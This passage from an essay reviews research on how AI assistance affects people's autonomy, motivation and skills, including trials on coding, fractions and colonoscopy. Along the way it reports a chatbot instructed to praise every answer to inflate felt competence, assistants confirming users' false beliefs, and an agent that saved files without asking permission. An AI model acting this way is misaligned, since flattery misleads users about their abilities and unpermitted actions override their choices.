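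Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam brought the two sides closer together in *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008). When the Chinese children in their experiments felt close to the adult who chose for them, they were as motivated as when they chose for themselves. Otherwise, they were more motivated if they could choose. The children accepted a choice made by someone they felt close to, as one would expect if endorsement matters more than independence.

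The large meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. Slemp and colleagues tested 18 of their correlations for an effect of a country's individualism and found one in only two. One of these, the correlation between support for autonomy and autonomous motivation (motivation that people experience as their own), was slightly *stronger* in collectivist countries. It was about .08 lower at the 90th percentile of individualism than at the 10th. But giving each country a single score hides the variation within it, which makes cultural differences harder to detect.

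I​n my view this reply succeeds, but it has a price.

Self-determination theory no longer includes the claim that people everywhere need to make their own decisions. This makes the need for autonomy easier to defend, but it also means nobody can cite the theory as proof that an assistant must leave decisions to its users. Autonomy, as the theory defines it, is also close to well-being itself. Hardly anyone would expect people to flourish while feeling pressured into things they don't believe in, and a critic could say that the theory applies universally partly because its claim is now so weak.

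### Effort that people and animals could avoid

Much less of this research is about competence. Slemp and colleagues found 235 samples that linked support for autonomy to satisfaction of the need for it, but only 47 that did the same for competence. But an older and more varied literature covers whether people and animals like to do things for themselves.

In *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959), the psychologist Robert White argued that animals and people have a motive to deal effectively with their surroundings, which he called effectance motivation. Most psychologists of the time explained behaviour through drives such as hunger, thirst and sex, but these did not explain well why monkeys take mechanical puzzles apart for no reward, or why small children keep banging things to see what happens. White reinterpreted other people's findings, so the paper has no experiment of its own to replicate.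 Researchers have often confirmed that animals and children explore and play without an outside reward, but curiosity could explain much of this just as well as a wish for competence.

Some animals will even work for food they could have for free. Glen Jensen (1963) let rats choose between pellets in a dish and pellets they had to earn by pressing a bar, and many of them earned a good share of their food. Researchers call this contrafreeloading and have since found it in many species, including pigeons and monkeys, though domestic cats mostly take the free food. The finding has replicated well, but researchers dispute what it means. In *Free food or earned food?* (1997), Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus explain it as a way of gathering information, because an animal that keeps using a food source learns whether it still works, which could save its life if the free food runs out. They also note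 that hungry animals do it less, so if animals do like earning their food, they act on that preference mainly when they are well fed.

The closest parallel in people is the "IKEA effect", named after the furniture company whose customers assemble their own purchases. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked people to fold origami and then bid for what they had made. The makers bid an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents. The effect disappeared when participants took their creations apart or didn't finish them, which suggests that completing something matters more than the work alone. The effect is fairly well established, since later studies have found it with other products, and Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) found it in five- and six-year-olds, though not in younger children. But people gain little skill by folding paper according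 to instructions, so the effect is better evidence that they value an accomplishment than that they value being competent.

People also dislike effort. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024), a meta-analysis of 170 studies, found that the more mental effort a task took, the more unpleasant it felt. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) describes how people avoid effort when they can, yet often value things more because of the effort they put in. The aversion is better established than the added value, which depends on circumstances such as whether people finish what they started.

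Timing explains part of the paradox. The trainee decides whether to use her assistant before she has done the work, when she faces the effort but hasn't yet felt the satisfaction of finishing. She could therefore underestimate how much doing it herself would be worth to her. She could also be right to use the assistant, since plenty of effort is just tedious.

### Motivation after working with AI

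If people value accomplishment, they might enjoy work less when AI does much of it. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 3,562 participants (*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, *Scientific Reports*, 2025). Participants did a writing or brainstorming task, either alone or with generative AI, and then did a different task alone.

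The AI system improved the first piece of work, but people who had used it did no better on the second. When they went back to working alone, their reported intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task itself, fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed roughly level among people who had worked alone throughout. Yet those who had used the AI system also felt more in control again once they worked alone, which is part of what self-determination theory says people need.

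A contrast effect could explain the boredom, since ordinary work may seem tedious after a task that AI has made easy. That would be a real problem for anyone who switches between the two all day, but it wouldn't show that AI reduces motivation in general. The participants were also doing short tasks set by strangers, so they may not have had much intrinsic motivation to lose.

Classroom studies are more favourable to AI. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) reviews research in which students in classes that used AI reported feeling more autonomous and competent than students in classes without it. These results are compatible with the online experiments, because the students described how they felt while they had AI, whereas Wu and colleagues measured how people felt after losing it.

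Vu and colleagues gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI system, but the same person played both. None of the differences in how well the two tutors met the students' needs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few students, the study could have missed all but large differences, but it gives no sign that merely believing a tutor is an AI system stops people from feeling competent. Some students felt more pressure with the "human" tutor because they were afraid of making mistakes or asking too many questions.

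### Feeling capable and being capable

The theory's scales measure only felt competence, so the trainee who pastes in her assistant's code could honestly score high on them.

This matters because people don't judge their own abilities well. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their actual performance. Felt and actual competence can even move in opposite directions. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) compared lectures with active problem-solving in physics classes at Harvard. Students learned more when they worked on the problems themselves, but they felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the struggle as a sign that they were learning badly.

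Slemp and colleagues similarly found that support for competence correlates at .49 with positive mood but at only .03 with academic performance, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such support may still help students learn, since teachers may give more of it to those who are struggling, and the estimate is based on only 14 samples. But a designer who checked only how supported and cheerful students felt would not find out whether they were learning.

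Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that a chatbot can make people feel more competent simply by telling them that they are effective. The researchers instructed the language model behind the chatbot, Chati, to validate each answer, praise it as useful and describe how it would shape an app. Participants who got this treatment rated their competence in the task at 5.94 out of 7, compared with 4.60 for those who didn't. The app was part of the experiment's cover story, and nobody tested whether the suggestions were any good.

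An AI assistant can also remove the experiences that would show people that they have misjudged their own ability. A beginner who writes her own code finds out that she has misunderstood something when the program fails. If the assistant fixes the error before she notices it, the program works and she has no reason to doubt her understanding.

The same problem arises with emotional support, where competence is harder to test. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed about 5,370 Reddit posts, with comments, from forums on AI companions, mental health, religion and related subjects. Many posters said that chatbots helped them to calm down, sort out their thoughts or cope with anxiety. Huang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots supporting users' need for competence, but call the resulting sense of competence "provisional and potentially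 misleading", because people may come to depend on the chatbot instead of learning to cope.

The study can illustrate this risk but can't show how common it is. The researchers interpreted what people wrote and did not measure how well anyone coped, and people who post about chatbots on Reddit may differ from other users. Some posts also suggest benefits. One person set limits on their own use and turned a favourite character into an "accountability partner" that sent them back to work. Another saw chatbots as a way for people with social anxiety to practise before talking to others. A third, who was also seeing a psychologist, relied heavily on a chatbot for help with anxiety, alcoholism and an abusive situation, and hoped it would never change.

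All three might score high on a scale of felt competence. To tell them apart, one would have to see how they manage without the chatbot.

Defenders of self-determination theory can reply that false confidence doesn't last, because people eventually have to do something without help. Where that is true, the need for competence gives designers a reason to protect people's actual ability. But if an AI assistant is always available and always encouraging, a person might keep feeling capable for years, and the theory's evidence would give no reason to think she was missing anything.

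## Does using AI weaken people's skills?

Much of the research at work and in classrooms only measures what people produce while they have an AI system, which shows how well the person and the system work together. To judge whether AI weakens people's skills, researchers need to know how well people perform after they lose the system, and which skills they never acquire because the system did the work.

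Performance with AI can be a very poor guide to how well people do without it. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them access to GPT‑4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, these students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

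Most experiments so far have studied people learning something new. A learner can improve with AI but still improve less than they would have without it, so researchers compare people who had AI with similar people who learned without it.

### Lower scores without the assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used before. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT‑4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15%, though Shen and Tamkin report 17%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would have beaten about 77% of the AI group.

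The AI group was not significantly faster either, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). Shen and Tamkin think this is because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to AI, but points out that half of the AI users in the experiment spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Excluding them, the AI group was 25% faster. Someone who works faster can do more tasks, and if she learns three quarters as much from each one, she needs to do a third more of them to learn the same amount. Goedecke doesn't claim that people make up the difference this way, and suspects that nothing really replaces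 working through code by hand. But the experiment measured what people learned from two tasks, so we don't know how much they would learn in a year.

People also seem to forget their own work faster after using AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 24% of the students who used AI couldn't recall any line of their code right after the session, and 41% couldn't at a later test. Among students who didn't use AI, the figure was 4% both times. However, the students without AI spent nearly twice as long on the third task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), which may explain part of the difference.

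Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger trials with 1,222 participants in total. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the trials and answered reading-comprehension questions in the third. The AI group had GPT‑5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the fraction problems and their solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping a problem was a sign of giving up.

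| Trial | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Effect on solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three with the assistant's help. This rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second trial used an unaided pretest instead. The effect was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

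In all three trials, the increase in skipped problems was about half the size of the gap in solved problems, so skipping could explain at most about half of that gap. The rest could come from less practice or less careful work. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. An adult who gives up on a fraction problem because she has just lost the assistant may be able to solve it the next day.

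A much smaller trial suggests that some effects do last. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the penalty for requesting help. Participants had to put six objects in the right order by following logical rules. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with or without access to help, then worked alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed one object's correct position per request. Each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, while a correct puzzle earned one point. The analysis covered 124 people.

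People asked for AI help twice as often when it was cheap (an average of 6.67 requests, against 3.33 when it was expensive), but the difference was statistically significant only under a lenient test. All three groups got faster between the first and last phases. The group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66, and the group with cheap help 1.32. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. If cheap help did harm, it slowed people's learning rather than taking away a skill they already had.

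People who had asked for help also did worse afterwards than people who hadn't (3.42 correct objects per minute compared with 3.86). This comparison is less informative than the one between the randomly assigned groups, because people who find the puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help.

### Higher scores after learning with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study and write an essay about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. One randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool, and about 70% did. Everyone then took a test without AI.

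Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. That is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move the median student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, when nobody had AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations. They also wrote better essays, so the benefit wasn't limited to remembering facts for a multiple-choice test.

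On average, both groups spent the same amount of time learning, but students with AI access spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the work more. So in this experiment, AI access made study time more productive.

Different instructions may explain much of the disagreement with Shen and Tamkin. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly by how well they performed. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could for a flat fee. A trainee who pastes tasks into an AI to meet a deadline is more like the programmers, while someone preparing for an exam is more like the students.

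Outside the laboratory, people can also use AI to spend less time studying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes data on 3.2 million interactions with an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do for them. Their results fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Other things changed in those years too, but these changes are what one would expect if many students spent the time they saved on something other than learning.

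AI tutors have a better record than ordinary assistants. Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a version of GPT‑4 that offered hints written by teachers and didn't hand over solutions. These students did 127% better than the control group on the practice problems, but there was no statistically detectable difference between the two groups on the exam. Even a large improvement in practice can therefore leave students roughly where they would have been without AI.

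A trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people had a more encouraging result. Participants had to practise communicating with empathy themselves, while an AI system evaluated their attempts and guided them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a very large improvement of 0.98 standard deviations across most of the skills measured.

Studies of earlier AI systems mostly found little effect on learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had used a code generator later scored 66% when they modified code by hand, and those who hadn't scored 58%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) found no significant effect in an experiment with 108 people learning to program. Both studies could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

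Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided performance of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This may be because the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from a good draft. If this pattern is common, AI could widen the skill gap between experts and beginners even while it improves everyone's work.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

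The studies that differ on the average effect are more consistent about which kinds of use are associated with learning. People who ask for explanations or hints tend to do well later, and people who ask for finished answers tend to do badly.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six groups. Seven people asked only conceptual questions, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65% on the quiz. Four had the assistant write everything and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code and averaged 24%, even though they took the longest. Two people had the assistant generate the code, then asked it questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%, the highest of any group. Two people can't establish much, but their scores suggest that a finished answer needn't prevent learning if the person then studies it.

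In Liu and colleagues' second fractions trial, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who had worked with AI or used it in mixed ways did better on the tests than the control group. Students who had let it write for them submitted better essays in the first session but had no advantage a week later. This group made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

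People chose how to use the assistant, so none of these comparisons is randomized. A student who wants to understand fractions is more likely to ask for a hint, and might have done well without one. Liu and colleagues gave a pretest and found no significant differences between the groups, but the pretest had only three easy problems, and another result suggests that it missed something. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had used AI, so those 37 people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. A similar difference could separate the people who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

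The randomized part of the trial shows that the assistant did some harm on average. About 88% of the AI group used it. If it had no effect on those who ignored it, the six-point gap between the AI and control groups means that its users lost about seven points on average. But the trial can't show how much of this loss fell on people who asked for hints.

Large datasets have the same problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for practice patterns that suggest reliance on AI. Stronger signs of reliance went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Among newer users who reached one such contest, a shift towards these patterns went with better performance without AI. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to practise more effectively,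 or perhaps only those who used it well qualified.

The best causal evidence is the trial by Bastani and colleagues, because they randomly assigned students either an ordinary assistant or one that gave hints. The students with hints avoided the drop in exam scores seen with the ordinary assistant. But the researchers did not control how students used the assistants. A student can click through hints without thinking, or work carefully through a full solution. The teachers' contributions to the hints may also have helped.

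Older research in psychology also suggests that the difference is real. People often remember more when practice is harder, for example when they have to recall an answer or correct their own mistakes. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties". An assistant removes the difficulty when it supplies the answer, but leaves most of it in place when it gives a good hint. Together with the Turkish trial, this research makes it likely that people learn less when AI does their thinking for them. It is still unclear how much less they learn, and whether nudging people to ask for hints would help those who would rather have the answer.

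### Do doctors lose a skill they already have?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an established skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Several AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland did without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the fall, it made the doctors worse at a task that can prevent cancer.

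But this was an observational study with no control group. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the fall could reflect changes over time, the season, or differences between the patients. Older people have more adenomas, so a younger group of patients would lower the rate even if the doctors were just as skilled. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

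*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which correlates with the adenoma rate but doesn't require a laboratory test.

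| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last. For the experienced doctors, AI made no significant difference at any stage.

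This weakens the case that AI erodes doctors' skills but doesn't refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might rely on AI while they have it and recover their skills after they stop using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have been at little risk of losing skill, because doctors who gain nothing from AI have probably not come to rely on it.

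The trial could also have missed a substantial effect. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

The trial could also have missed harm to the inexperienced doctors. On average, they did their final colonoscopies about 17 months after their first ones in the trial, and doctors usually improve with experience. If AI had held back that improvement, the trial would have counted them as unchanged. Only a control group that never used AI could rule this out. Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that unaided detection didn't decline over three years of AI use, but their result has the same weakness.

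### Which skills are worth keeping?

Even if AI does weaken some skills, the loss need not matter, as Sharma and colleagues' example of navigating by the stars shows. A driver with satellite navigation can tell without the stars that she has arrived in the wrong town, and she can follow road signs if the signal fails. A ship's captain has more reason to keep the skill in waters where someone might jam the signal. So whether losing a skill matters depends on what else the person can fall back on, as well as on how good the machine usually is.

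Some skills are necessary for checking AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think that remembering the exact syntax of a programming language will matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They consider debugging, reading code and understanding its concepts more important, because people need these skills to tell whether AI-written code is correct. The largest gap in the experiment was in debugging, which is more worrying than trainees forgetting syntax. People may not always be able to check more capable systems, but a beginner who can't find an error in today's code has to rely on the assistant being right.

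AI can mislead people even when they have the skill to do a task themselves. Sánchez describes studies in which capable readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. Preserving a skill may therefore do little good unless people also use it before they accept the AI's answer.

Other skills matter because people need them to learn something else. Adults can leave fractions to a calculator, but Liu and colleagues argue that children who never master them will struggle with algebra. An assistant that does a child's fractions for her could therefore also make it harder for her to learn algebra later.

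Skills of judgement are harder to hand over without giving up some autonomy. The man who asks an assistant to write to his brother may not care whether he can write a good letter. But if he works out whether he is sorry by writing, leaving it to the assistant could make him less able to decide what he thinks. The experiments on fractions and code don't test this kind of loss.

Finally, people care about some skills for their own sake. An amateur sailor may love finding her way by the stars and not want a device that does it better. If the trainee took up programming because she enjoys solving problems, an assistant that solves them all takes away what she enjoys, even if her software improves. If she wants only the software, this reason doesn't apply to her.

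For doctors, patients' interests usually come first. An expert quoted by the UK's Science Media Centre imagined one side of the debate asking "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other answering that an unsupervised, biased system could make mistakes on a massive scale. The first side has some support from a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 14.4 percentage points, from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors gained that much whenever they used AI and lost six points, as in the Polish study, whenever they didn't, patients would benefit overall as long as doctors used AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies.

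But those figures come from different doctors and hospitals, and the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from AI. If that is typical of experienced doctors, even a small loss of unaided skill would leave their patients worse off.

Keeping a skill also takes time that people could spend on something else. Goedecke points out that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and speculates that engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their code by hand to keep their skills. That might be reasonable for someone who has to find errors in a hospital's software, but it would be a lot to ask of someone who builds a small website once a year and can easily see whether it works.

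## Do people act as if they valued autonomy and competence when they use AI?

Many people seem to be using AI more even though they fear it will weaken their skills. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* describes what appears to be the same survey. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of physicians who used AI every day rose from 10% to 38%, and the share of nurses from 16% to 32%.

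These figures needn't conflict. The doctors who worry may not be the ones who use AI every day, and some daily users may work for hospitals that expect them to use it. Doctors who rely on AI every day also have more reason to worry about relying on it. These fears don't show that doctors value competence for its own sake, either. The survey's definition of deskilling includes getting worse at spotting the AI system's mistakes, which would worry any doctor who cares about her patients.

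Researchers can look at what people choose and what they rate highly, as well as what they say they value, and the results don't always agree.

### Worse for everyone else

Doctors worry about their juniors' skills as well as their own. In another survey of physicians, described in EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among today's medical students and residents.

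The general public is pessimistic too. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53% of US adults said AI will worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% said AI will improve it. According to Futurism, the same poll of just over 5,000 people found a smaller gap for problem-solving, with 38% expecting AI to make people worse at it and 29% expecting AI to make them better. In a later poll, reported in Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), opinions about AI's effect on making difficult decisions also leaned slightly negative.

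People are more positive about their own use. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports that more people thought chatbots helped their own creativity and knowledge than hurt them. But adults under 30 were evenly divided on creativity, according to Pew's *Unlike older Americans, adults under 30 are just as likely to think* (2026).

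The two polls asked different questions, so both sets of answers could be right. Someone might think chatbots help her now but AI in general will do harm later. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. But if AI is already making people less creative, many users must be wrong about its effect on them. Someone who thinks this happens only to others has no reason to change her habits.

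All of these polls record people's predictions. A person can expect AI to make her less creative without minding much, so her answer doesn't show how much she values creativity.

### Tasks that people would hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked more directly what people want. They had 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rate tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in total. The workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job. They then said, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

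Shao and colleagues count an average answer above 3 as a positive attitude to automation, and 46.1% of the tasks met that threshold. But 3 means "moderately", and only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more. Strong opposition was about as rare, with 6% of tasks averaging 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for high-value work, which workers gave in 69% of the responses that were at least moderately in favour. A worker who gives that reason may care a great deal about being good at her job but not think that the task is part of what makes her good at it.

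Workers in arts, design and media were much less willing to automate their work, with positive averages for only 17.1% of their tasks. Several were happy for AI to organise their work but not to create it. Across all occupations, people were less keen to automate the tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, so enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation in willingness to automate.

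Workers and AI experts also rated how much collaboration between the worker and the AI system each task would need, from none to essential. Workers gave a higher rating than experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same rating for 26.9%, and a lower one for about a quarter. Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more agency than experts consider technically necessary. But workers rated how much collaboration a task *needs*, and a worker who thinks that AI makes mistakes would give a high rating even if she wanted to be rid of the task. Among workers who voiced any concern, the most common was distrust of AI's accuracy and reliability. The gap is therefore weak evidence that workers value control for its own sake.

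Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had used AI before nearly the same automation question, about everyday life as well as work. They were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate mental health, physical health and professional tasks. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings and other factors.

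Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI system should do the task. They conclude that people often want the system to do much of the work while keeping some involvement, oversight or final authority themselves. In about two thirds of the answers, people asked for help or guidance, and in nearly half they asked the system to do the task itself. But in only 8.8% did they explicitly reserve the right to review, approve or override what it did. Some of the others may have taken that right for granted and not mentioned it, since nobody asked them about it.

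When people assign work to others, they also consider whether the others will enjoy it. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to play a manager assigning each project to a human worker or an AI system. When the stakes were low, about 30 points of enjoyment for the worker, on a 100-point scale, made up for a 10-point disadvantage in accuracy. When the stakes were high, about 61 points were needed to make up for the same disadvantage. So people will give up some quality to let someone else enjoy their work, but less when quality matters more. The participants were only playing managers, though, and enjoying a task is different from being good at it.

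### Advisors and delegates

Surveys like these ask people to imagine an ideal AI system. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave 243 people real ones. In groups of three, participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and the better they traded, the more they earned. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

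- **Advisor:** recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- **Coach:** gave feedback on a move the player had planned.
- **Delegate:** made the move for the player, who could not veto it.

The same language model provided all three kinds of help, and players could always ignore it. Afterwards, the researchers asked players which kind of help they would want if they played again. The Advisor was chosen by 44%, no AI at all by 21%, the Delegate by 19% and the Coach by 15%.

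Yet only the Delegate seemed to improve results. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the highest possible gain. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, though this advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The Advisor and the Coach made no clear difference.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants that the model traded better than people usually do, so those who chose the Advisor may have expected to earn more with it. One participant who wanted no AI wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own", which is a belief about results. Without knowing what each person expected to earn, we can't tell whether participants gave up money to stay in control, as many did in the laboratory experiments with lotteries, or how much the decision itself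 was worth to them.

Participants' use of the Advisor and the Delegate also differed less than their stated preferences did. When they had the Advisor, 72% used it for at least one proposal, and 65% did when they had the Delegate. Many people who wouldn't pick the Delegate for another game had still let it act for them.

The Advisor's popularity fits one laboratory result. In the German coin-toss experiment, many people accepted a preselected option when they remained free to look at the others. An Advisor similarly saves the player some thinking and leaves them the final decision.

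People don't always know in advance which decisions they want to keep. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes students who used an AI agent, which can answer questions and also take actions such as saving files. They generally rated its work as successful, but some regretted that it had acted without their permission. Several were surprised that it had saved a schedule to their files without telling them. This "delegation regret" was strongest in an email task. That task also had the lowest average success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other four, so disappointment with the result may explain some of the regret.

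### Wanting a choice that hurts

Some people are glad to have decisions made for them. One participant who chose the Delegate wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision". In the survey by Shao and colleagues, respondents gave stress as a reason in about a quarter of the responses in favour of automation. An AI system that takes over such choices may give these people what they want.

But people can also want to keep a choice that makes them miserable. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents who had faced a decision about ending their newborn's life support. Parents usually made that decision in the United States, while doctors usually made it in France. The researchers also ran three laboratory studies in which people imagined being in this position. Those who made the choice themselves felt worse and found it harder to cope than those whose doctor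 made the same choice for them, yet they resented the idea of giving up the choice.

Imagining such a decision is very different from making it, French and American parents differ in other ways besides who decides, and nobody in these studies handed the choice to a machine. But the results show why satisfaction is a poor test of whether people value autonomy. A hospital that asked parents only how they felt afterwards would conclude that doctors should decide, and many parents would object.

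### What users give a thumbs-up

The largest study of how people rate conversations that may cost them some autonomy is by Sharma and colleagues. Their 1.5 million conversations with Claude came from one week in December 2025. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning the potential of a conversation to cause situational disempowerment. They distinguished three forms:

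- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that the government is spying on him.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** someone lets the assistant make moral judgements for him, such as whether his partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion potential:** someone lets the assistant make or carry out decisions that involve his values, such as what to write to his brother.

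One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe form, reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate cases were more frequent. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

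The users were usually active participants. In conversations where the AI could distort their value judgements, they almost always asked it for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answer.

Sharma and colleagues examined whether people liked these conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three forms got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below the baseline when users had visibly acted against their own values or judgement.

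That last result is weaker evidence that people value autonomy than it may seem, because it partly reflects how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on the user expressing regret, and someone who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who acted against their values and never realised it would not appear in this group.

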